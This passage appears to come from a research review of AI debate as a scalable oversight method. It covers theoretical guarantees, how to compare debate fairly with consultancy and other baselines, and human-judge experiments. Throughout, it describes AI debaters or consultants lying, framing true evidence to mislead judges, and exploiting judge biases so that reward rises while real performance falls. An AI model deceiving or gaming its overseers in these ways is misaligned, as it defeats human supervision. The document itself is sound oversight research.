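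The theorem's compute allowance for the estimator also includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99, so the prover can use only a few at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because its construction needs the correct answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires the estimator to adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed (a Stackelberg equilibrium), whereas in ordinary training both models keep changing.

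### How many debates it takes to catch a flaw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these limits. Its guarantee holds for every individual question, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The first debater splits its claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true or false. If the critic can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, the first debater loses. Otherwise the critic picks one sub-claim at random, so it never has to know which one is false, and the debaters repeat the process on that sub-claim. After d rounds, a person judges a single small claim.

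Li and colleagues measure this dependence by fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability measure ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ. The critic picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the wrongly labelled sub-claims form one of these sets, so the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrongly labelled sub-claim.

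Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 produces a ρ of 66/17, or just under 4. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a paper that does not support the claim. If the first debater had said that only 50 papers support the claim, finding one that does not would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

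The chance of reaching a false small claim after d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 sub-claims per step, a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64. At that rate, one debate would usually miss the flaw, and catching it 99% of the time would take 293 independent runs, because (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01. If a person spends five minutes on the final judgement in each run, the total is about 24 hours.

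The protocol does very well against an exhaustive check of all 99³ (970,299) small claims, which would take some 81,000 hours. But the practical alternative is an expert who reviews the work directly. If an equally reliable review takes ten hours, the debate loses, and if it takes a hundred hours, the debate wins. Small changes in the argument's structure can reverse the result:

| Sensitivity (ρ) | Rounds (d) | Minimum chance of catching a flaw per run | Runs for 99% detection | Hours of judging |
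|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 | 35 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 1,177 | 98 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 384 |

These hours don't include running the debaters. A better protocol could reduce the hours, but Li and colleagues prove that it would still need about ρᵈ judgements if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the only way to learn what the judge thinks is to ask. For 99% reliability in the 1-in-64 case, the minimum is 63 judgements, or a little over five hours.

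Training may need fewer runs, because it does not require a reliable verdict on each answer. If correct answers always win and false ones lose one debate in 64, honest answers earn a higher average reward, and a model can learn from that difference over many answers through reinforcement learning. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal takes around ρᵈ debates, or about 64 in this example. Each debate could concern a different answer. The theory does not establish how long a model would take to learn from such a rare penalty.

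An argument may not need a critic if it is stable, meaning that a small fraction of wrong human judgements cannot change its outcome. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. For stable arguments, they prove results that need only a single model and a judge who makes spot checks. If at least 5% of the judgements would have to be wrong to change the outcome, 90 random checks of an argument with a changed outcome would include a wrong judgement 99% of the time. At five minutes each, the checks would take seven and a half hours. The full protocol adds steps to stop the model from changing its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check.

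Random spot checks require an explicit description of the whole computation in advance, whereas debaters can split up a problem as they go. Spot checks also cannot work if the outcome depends on every judgement. Where they do apply, though, they are another baseline that debate has to beat.

### Which assumptions are doubtful

The guarantees apply to debaters that play optimally, or at least follow the prescribed strategy. Optimal play is a doubtful assumption for current models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats learning as central to scalable oversight because a winning strategy may exist that no model can learn. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both models become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. The critic's job can also be harder than the theory suggests. In 2026 experiments on mathematics,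 Kenton and colleagues found that the critic had to derive the answer independently, which is much harder than pointing to a local error.

Another assumption is that the judge is reliable on small claims. This is plausible for narrow factual checks, but when flaws are rare, modest error rates make dishonest debaters hard to detect. Suppose the judge gets 5% of small claims wrong in the 1-in-64 example. An honest debater then loses 5% of its debates, and a dishonest one may lose only 6.4%. It would take thousands of debates to tell the two apart with confidence, so the 293 runs would no longer be enough. Repeating each judgement with different people helps only if their errors are random.

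Correct small judgements may not be enough either. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can frame true evidence strategically to influence how people interpret it, and a guarantee of correctness does not cover that influence.

Stable decompositions are plausible for questions that draw on many pieces of evidence, such as whether a drug works. They are much less plausible for a mathematical proof, where one false step can ruin the conclusion, or for a program that a single bug can break. Developers can sometimes add redundancy to a program, for example by requiring several tests of the same behaviour. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write machine-checkable proofs and keeping prover-estimator debate for fuzzier claims. Mathematics and code are convenient for experiments because their answers are easy to check, but they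 are often poor examples of the stable arguments that the newer protocols require.

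## How to set up a fair comparison

The design of a comparison can determine its result. On one set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat open consultancy by 14 points. When they reran the judging on the same debates with a stronger judge and a simpler prompt, the lead shrank to 2 points. The five steps below reduce the risk that such choices determine the result without anyone noticing.

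### Step 1: Choose the baseline

The table ranks six baselines from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Baseline | What the judge works from | Why it is easy or hard to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | One argument, which defends the wrong answer half the time | The argument can mislead the judge |
| Direct question answering | The question alone | The judge gets nothing from the stronger model |
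| Answer-only judging | The question and the proposed answer | Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one |
| Open consultancy | The proposed answer and the stronger model's case for it | The stronger model is usually right |
| Repeated judging with a majority vote | The question and answer, judged several times | Random mistakes tend to cancel out |
| A judge with more thinking time | The question and answer, with more tokens to reason in | The judge may find the flaw that a critic would have found |

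Assigned consultancy can leave the judge worse off than no help. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), a judge was much worse at telling true answers from false ones after questioning an assigned consultant than when it answered alone. Answer-only judging usually beats direct question answering. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the debaters could solve 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly, though a yes-or-no verdict is also easier to guess. Open consultancy gives results close to those of answer-only judging. In the same experiments, hearing the stronger model defend its answer raised one judge's score by 3 points and lowered another's by 1.5.

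Voting and extra thinking rank highest because they use the protocol's extra compute on the judge. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Voting removes random errors, while extra thinking may also fix errors that judges consistently make when they answer quickly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or made their judgments worse. But those judges predate models trained to reason at length, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) cites newer evidence that reasoning models are better at checking answers. A comparison using 2026 models should therefore include a judge that can use as many tokens for thinking as the debaters use for arguing.

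Many debate experiments have used assigned consultancy as their main baseline. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that this baseline is artificially weak. He prefers open consultancy, with the consultant trained to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model that would otherwise mislead the judge earns more reward by defending the truth. Assigned consultancy loses this advantage because the consultant can't choose which answer to defend.

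Roger also describes a case where open consultancy would beat debate. In it, luck largely determines how convincing the judge finds an argument. Correct arguments score 1 on average and wrong ones −1, with a standard deviation of 10. A debate compares two such scores, so the right answer wins only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the luck does best by always choosing the correct answer, because its average score is higher. In Roger's procedure, the consultant's choice becomes the final answer.

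One researcher who had used random assignment replied that it keeps the comparison clean. If a consultant picks the right answer 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by deferring to it, leaving little room to see what the supervision adds. Open consultancy would be fairly compared with open debate, in which the model also picks its own answer. Khan, another debate researcher, disputed the premise that truth is easier to defend in consultancy. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational one day and a plausible argument that it is irrational another day, whereas a debate judge sees both arguments and has to choose.

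Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. He agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable models, but researchers would need thought experiments to work out when. So random assignment can help a researcher measure how much information an argument conveys, but it is a poor guide to allocating resources.

### Step 2: Choose the measure

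A judge that agrees with everything can still score high on accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. In the open consultancy experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that had no hidden source, so a judge that always agreed would have scored 84% without checking any answers.

Macro-F1 shows this because it scores correct and wrong answers separately. The F1 score for wrong answers is twice the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, divided by the sum of all its rejections and all the wrong answers. The F1 score for correct answers is calculated the same way from acceptances, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The table gives these scores for two invented judges, each shown 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

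| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 0 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| F1 for correct answers | 160/180 = 0.89 | 128/150 = 0.85 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 28/50 = 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Youden's index | 0 | 0.5 |

Judge A is more accurate but useless, because it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy can favor such a judge, and they had seen that consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree. The last row is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simple model of reinforcement learning, the trained model gets better if this difference is positive, gets worse if it is negative, and learns nothing if it is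 zero, as with Judge A.

Macro-F1 also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If half the answers were wrong and Judge B had the same error rates on right and wrong answers, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.75, while Youden's index would stay at 0.5. Every method in a comparison should therefore judge the same set of answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on how often current models are honest. They run a protocol twice on each question, with the model arguing for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in the other. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model defended. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the probability for the true answer minus the logarithm of the probability for the false one. If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, the difference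 is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge accepts every argument, it gives both answers a probability of 1 and the difference is 0, however honest the model usually is.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant without logarithms, equal to twice the gap between the two probabilities, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge answering alone, 1.23 for a judge that read a single argument, and 0.28 to 0.37 for assigned consultancy. Debate therefore widened the gap between truth and lie by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with the judge alone. They tested only 100 school mathematics problems with one weak judge, GPT-4o mini. They also assumed that models lie as skilfully on request as they would of their own accord.

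For a protocol meant for training, the most direct measure is the trained model's accuracy on tasks where its answers can be checked independently. Weak-to-strong experiments usually convert this accuracy into the performance gap recovered. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs, with an AI judge predicting which tests each program would pass. The untrained model scored 0.49 on held-out problems. Training on real test results raised its best score to 0.90, compared with 0.87 using a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 using a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward rose while performance on the real tests fell, so a rising reward is not evidence that training works. They ran each judge only once, but a run took 64 hours of computing on an H100 chip, so small tests of this kind are practical.

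Detecting small leads also requires many questions. With about 970 programming problems, Elasky and colleagues could reliably detect differences as small as 3 to 5 points. With 120 logic puzzles, they measured a lead of 14 points for one pair of models, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 23.

### Step 3: Match the budgets

The compute budget should include everything the protocol generates, even text the judge never sees. In Kenton and colleagues' main debates, two debaters spoke in each of three rounds and chose every speech from four drafts. That takes 24 drafts and six selections before the judge starts reading, whereas direct question answering takes one call to the judge. Using a single draft per speech barely reduced the judge's accuracy, so a developer should estimate compute for that version. Kenton and colleagues also found that judging every debate twice, with the answers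 in both orders, did not improve average accuracy over judging it once in a random order, which takes half the judging compute.

Tokens are a good unit when every participant is the same model. For instance, Gould and colleagues included a token-matched control in their debate training experiment. When a large model presents arguments to a small one, money is the better unit because their tokens have different prices.

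With a human judge, reading time can outweigh both. Six speeches of 150 words add 900 words to the judge's reading. At 250 words a minute and $60 an hour, reading them costs $3.60. Having GPT-5.2 Pro read the same words would cost about 2.5 cents.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage came just from more computation. They gave the judge two independent consultants, each with its own answer, to match the answer-generation effort in debate. This produced no clear gain for one pair of models (macro-F1 went from 0.70 to 0.72) and a loss for the other (0.69 to 0.64), so a second consultant was a poor substitute for a critic in this test. The judge gave a separate verdict on each consultant's answer, so the control did not test better uses of the extra computation, such as having the judge vote repeatedly or think longer about one answer. Kenton and colleagues note a 2023 finding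 by Huang and colleagues that copies of a model debating to improve their own answers did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

### Step 4: Compute the break-even cost

A more accurate label is worth more because errors weaken the average push that labels give the model. If labels are wrong at random 25% of the time, three push the model in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the wrong direction, so the average push is half as strong as with clean labels. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the average push by 1 − 2e. Plesner and colleagues derive the same factor for reinforcement learning when an error reverses all the scores for a question.

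Label errors weaken the signal without reducing the random scatter between labels. Averaging n labels reduces that scatter by a factor of √n, so a signal half as strong needs four times as many labels. A label with error rate e is therefore worth about (1 − 2e)² as much as a clean one. The break-even cost multiple is the protocol label's worth divided by the baseline label's.

Suppose a direct label is 75% accurate and costs 1 unit, while a debate label is 80% accurate and costs 3. The direct label is worth 0.5² = 0.25 of a clean one, and the debate label 0.6² = 0.36. The break-even multiple is 0.36 / 0.25 = 1.44, so debate is too expensive at 3. The same five-point gain is worth much more when the baseline is close to guessing:

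| Baseline accuracy | Protocol accuracy | Break-even cost multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 4.00 |
| 60% | 65% | 2.25 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.44 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.27 |

Other ways of valuing labels give similar results. *Who Said What* (2017) measures a label's worth by how much information it carries about the truth. On a digit-recognition task, this method predicted that 60,000 labels with 20% accuracy would be worth about 1,150 clean ones, and the real figure was about 1,000. For the debate example, it gives a break-even multiple of 1.47, while Rad and colleagues' model of late-stage training gives 1.30.

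The developer could also spend the same 3 units on three direct labels for the same answer and take the majority. If the labellers' errors are independent, the majority is right 84.4% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25), compared with 80% for debate. If the labellers always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 75% of the time, and debate is more accurate.

Real errors fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. Suppose some answers fool every direct labeller and errors on the rest are independent. The three-label majority then beats debate until about 18 of the 25 errors per 100 labels come from answers that fool everyone. A developer can estimate the proportion of shared errors by collecting several labels for each answer in a set whose correctness is known. There are also better ways to combine labels than a simple majority. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation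 for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves that its method can reach the same accuracy with significantly fewer labels.

The formula has several limits:

- **Expensive answers.** It assumes that the answers cost nothing. If a long agent run costs 10 units to produce, a direct label brings the total to 11 and a debate label to 13. The cost multiple is then only 1.18, so debate beats a single direct label. Three direct labels would also bring the total to 13, however, and would still win if their errors were independent.
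- **Lopsided errors.** If a judge accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, or the reverse, Youden's index should replace 1 − 2e. Judge B in Step 2 is 78% accurate, but its labels are worth about as much as those of a judge with 25% random errors.
- **Plentiful labels.** *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that neural networks can learn despite almost any amount of noise if they have enough clean labels. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the scores for a question 20% of the time, and the trained model's average score fell by less than a point, though the true loss could be nearly 3. A developer with labels to spare may gain little from paying for better ones.
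- **The pattern of errors.** When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual test results instead, an error rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 0.90 to 0.85. They ran this version only twice, but the result suggests that two judges with the same error rate can train models of different quality.
- **Errors that the model can exploit.** The formula covers only random errors, not a bias that the model learns to exploit. Rad and colleagues also note that a judge's error rates may drift as the model it trains changes. The error rate in the formula should therefore come from answers by a model that has already trained against the judge.

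### Step 5: Check for hidden help

Debate can win because the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. A win in such a test may show only that quotations from a text help someone who has not read it. Kenton and colleagues added a condition in which the judge read the source, and every judge did best that way. Any test that withholds the source from the judge needs this condition, because a developer who has the source can often just give it to the judge.

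The task can also distort the result. A saturated test hides any benefit, and a faulty answer key can penalize a protocol for correct answers. Elasky and colleagues found quality problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming test. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly produced ten entries, but the test required nine. In an earlier experiment on this benchmark, judges wrongly accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to the faulty tasks.

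Uneven prompt tuning is harder to spot. The original judge prompt in their main experiment told the judge to distrust the model's defence of its answer and to work through an example. The critic had no equally elaborate instructions. Elasky and colleagues then tried a simpler judge prompt and a stronger judge on the same transcripts, with these results:

| Judge and prompt (macro-F1 × 100) | Answer-only judging | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over open consultancy |
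|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-billion-parameter judge, original prompt | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35-billion-parameter judge, simpler prompt | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122-billion-parameter judge, original prompt | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122-billion-parameter judge, simpler prompt | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate's lead shrank because the baselines improved, while its own score hardly changed. The remaining 1.9-point lead is not statistically significant. About half of the original lead came from a prompt that hurt the smaller judge's performance when it heard only one side. Replacing the smaller judge with the stronger one helped almost as much as giving the smaller judge a debate, but the stronger judge was the same model as the debaters, so a developer who made that switch would have to trust the stronger model with the verdict.

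A simpler prompt lowered the score of every method when the judge was gpt-oss-20B, which is from another model family, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format. Researchers should therefore tune the prompt separately for each method and judge, giving each the same number of attempts and using questions that are not in the final test.

The baseline can also have a hidden advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates. They suggest training the judge on debates before comparing debate with the baseline. That would be a fairer test of what debate can do, but the comparison should count the extra training among the resources debate uses.

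## Debate with human judges

Between 2022 and 2026, at least seven papers tested whether debate, or a simpler related method, helps people judge answers. Most compared it with assigned consultancy, the easiest baseline to beat. For someone buying labels, a more useful comparison is with a person who spends the same amount of time using a search engine, but only two of the seven papers measured anything similar.

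### Short debates about a story the judge can search

The earliest experiments used QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read the stories and defended either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. They saw the full story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

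The quotations helped workers answer correctly, but adding the arguments gave no further benefit. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that hurried readers had often chosen and careful readers had named as the most tempting. Workers scored 68.0% on these questions with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations also cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54, because clicking on one took the worker to the relevant passage in the story.

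Workers who had only the story could skim it or use the browser's find function, which is close to having a search engine. Debate beat this baseline by about four points on these questions, but showing workers the same quotations without arguments did slightly better. At the rates Parrish and colleagues paid, the two arguments for a question cost about $3.60, compared with about 44 cents for a worker's verdict.

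*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round so that each side could reply, with ten writers producing the rebuttals. The judges were the best 16 of 32 candidates and had up to five minutes for each judgement. With the story and the quotations, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time and abstained on about 8% of questions. Their accuracy was 72.8% when they also saw the arguments and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals too. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not change that.

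### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. Software highlighted the quotations to show the judge they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the baseline, assigned consultancy, the consultant had twice as much space per round. The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

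| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate beat assigned consultancy by ten points and took fewer rounds. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled, since the team introduced consultancy four months after it began collecting debates. With GPT-4 debaters, there was no detectable difference. The score in the last column is higher when judges are confident and right, lower when they are confident and wrong, and slightly lower for every extra round. A judge who gave even odds at the start and stopped there would score −1, and only human debate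 scored higher than that.

Consultancy with GPT-4 did well partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled experts make debate better and consultancy worse. If that trend continues, debate will matter more as models become more persuasive, but the trend rests on only two levels of skill.

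*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also hid the story from judges but used better AI debaters, which revised their arguments after criticism or picked the best of several drafts. Some of the human judges read a finished transcript, while others could question the models. Judges were more accurate under every protocol, including consultancy, than when they had only the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) give the human judges' best accuracy as 88% in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

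### Better judgement or better evidence

A judge who cannot see the story starts with about 50% confidence in the correct answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' initial estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Any method that shows the judge the relevant sentences will raise that confidence, so a large gain may reflect good retrieval of evidence rather than better judgement.

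The results with the visible story support this explanation, because all of the benefit there came from the quotations. The mistakes in the hidden-story experiment also support it. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had left out important evidence.

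Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though consultancies revealed more of the story on average (5.8% versus 3.5%), so the amount of evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Debate adds a second person who searches for quotations that the first would rather leave out. One question in the two-round experiment was whether an alien ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. In the story, the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. A consultant arguing for the bounty-hunter answer has no reason to quote that line, but an opposing debater does.

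In these debates, both sides are still retrieving quotations for the judge. An experimenter could test whether the arguments add anything by showing some judges only the quotations from both sides. Parrish and colleagues ran this test with judges who had the story. Michael and colleagues used judges without the story but did not run the test.

The distinction matters because many of the tasks that need oversight have nothing to quote. A judge can rely completely on a verified quotation, but if two models disagree about whether a plan is safe or a step in a proof is valid, no software can highlight the correct part. In this experiment, the judge could also have read the story, which takes about 20 minutes at 250 words a minute, and readers without a time limit had all answered these questions correctly. A session averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading, so debate saved the judge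 perhaps 16 minutes, but only after both debaters had read the story. AI debaters can do that reading quickly, and the judge saves more time when the source is longer. However, a model that only picked out the best quotations for each answer might save just as much.

Michael and colleagues did not measure how accurately judges would have answered if given the story for the same four minutes. They chose questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the text, but that is weak evidence of how readers would do with four minutes.

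### Claims that people already have opinions about

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with prior beliefs about the questions, so they used 121 claims about COVID-19 rather than questions about obscure science fiction stories. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge gave a verdict, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one assigned consultant, and then gave a second verdict. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

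Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate thus beat both the judges' initial verdicts and assigned consultancy. Its lead over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream group, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's five-point lead was not statistically significant.

All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore selected and already had practice. Their first verdicts were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, but careful people may still gain more from hearing arguments.

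The consultancy sessions also let us estimate how debate would have compared with an open consultant, which chooses its own answer. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to an open consultant that chose correctly 70% of the time, their accuracy would be about 70%, the same as with debate. A consultant that was right more often would beat debate, which is not a demanding standard for a current model with good sources.

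Judges had no access to sources, and nobody measured how well they would have done with 11 minutes and a search engine. There is reason to think they would have done well, because when Rahman and colleagues searched Google for material for the debaters, factual sources were plentiful and easy to find, while misinformation often took targeted searches of unreliable sites.

The gain in accuracy is also small for the time it took. By the break-even formula, a label that is 70.1% accurate is worth about 2.3 times as much as one that is 63.2% accurate. If a first verdict takes one minute, a debate takes the judge 11 times as long. Debate could still be the better use of time if people make the same errors in their first verdicts, which is likely on a subject where whole groups hold the same mistaken belief.

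### Deferring to the model

If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by accepting every answer, so a protocol that brings the judge to 72% produces worse final answers than accepting everything. Recchia and colleagues made this comparison in two experiments. The comparison is not possible in studies with assigned consultancy, where deferring to the consultant gives only 50%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They talked to GPT-3.5, which had the right answer to exactly three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answers. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round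 debate. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy (73% with them, 69% without), but they did help on the questions that the model got wrong.

Always accepting the model's answer is harder to beat as a way of choosing answers than as a way of training a model, because a judge who accepts everything has a Youden's index of zero and teaches the model nothing. In this experiment, people gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, and their overall accuracy implies that they agreed with it on about 82% of the questions it got right, for an index of about 0.2. Their verdicts could therefore have taught a model something, though each was worth only about a twenty-fifth of a correct label. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it, so people did not correct all 72 errors on their own.

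The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. Online research in this experiment made people more confident even in wrong answers, and the $15 bonus that later participants could earn for each correct answer did not prevent that.

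Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they scored 73%. This is the only direct measurement in the seven papers of how well people do with a search engine alone. The score almost exactly matches those of the assisted groups, but ten people are too few for a precise comparison, and their results varied widely. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Choosing good researchers might therefore improve accuracy more than either protocol did. The freelancers cost $17.50 per question and were, on average, slightly less accurate than GPT-4's own answers.

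Neither protocol was a full debate, so a full debate might still beat deference. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a modern frontier model.

### Stronger debaters and unfamiliar technology

The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), collected 507 human judgements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten technologies that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some research and lost interest. Each participant chose between two answers like these, read a debate of about 600 words and chose again. Roughly half the participants began with a false belief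 about the technology in general, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever flown reliably.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition, while assigned consultancy did not help. The final figure is less impressive than the gain. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 57.6% is compatible with guessing. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before going on to discuss them, which allows a better estimate:

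| Participants | Number | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5 | 58.6 |
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Overall, debate raised accuracy by ten points rather than 16, and the final 58.6% is clearly above chance. The main group started unusually low, which left it more room to improve. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 without making them more accurate.

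Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes did not make people more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after), though it made them more confident. The researchers also sorted existing verdicts into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of the groups and a vote weighted by confidence in 65.3%, a difference of two groups. These people never met, so the figures show what a developer could get by combining separate labels.

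The majority's accuracy is about what independent errors would produce. Three people who are each right 58.6% of the time should reach a correct majority about 63% of the time. Before the debate, the majority was right in only 43.1% of the groups, because voting cannot help when the typical voter is no better than chance. Debate made the individual verdicts slightly informative, and voting then combined that information. For training, a weighted vote is about three times as useful as a single label from the 324 judges, but it takes three judges, so it has little advantage over collecting three separate labels.

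A better use of confidence may be to discard doubtful verdicts. In the first two groups, verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level.

Unaided judges did no better than chance, so their labels were worth almost nothing, and debate would be worth buying at nearly any multiple of their price. Debate may still be worse than looking things up. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult the internet, books or chatbots, so it is unknown how they would have scored with a search engine. The true statements came from reliable public sources such as NASA, and a few minutes of searching would probably have settled many of the questions. Labels from the debate were 58.6% accurate, which makes each worth about a thirty-fourth of a correct one. If searching made people right 90% of the time, each of their labels would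 be worth more than 20 from the debate.

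## Debate with weaker AI models as judges

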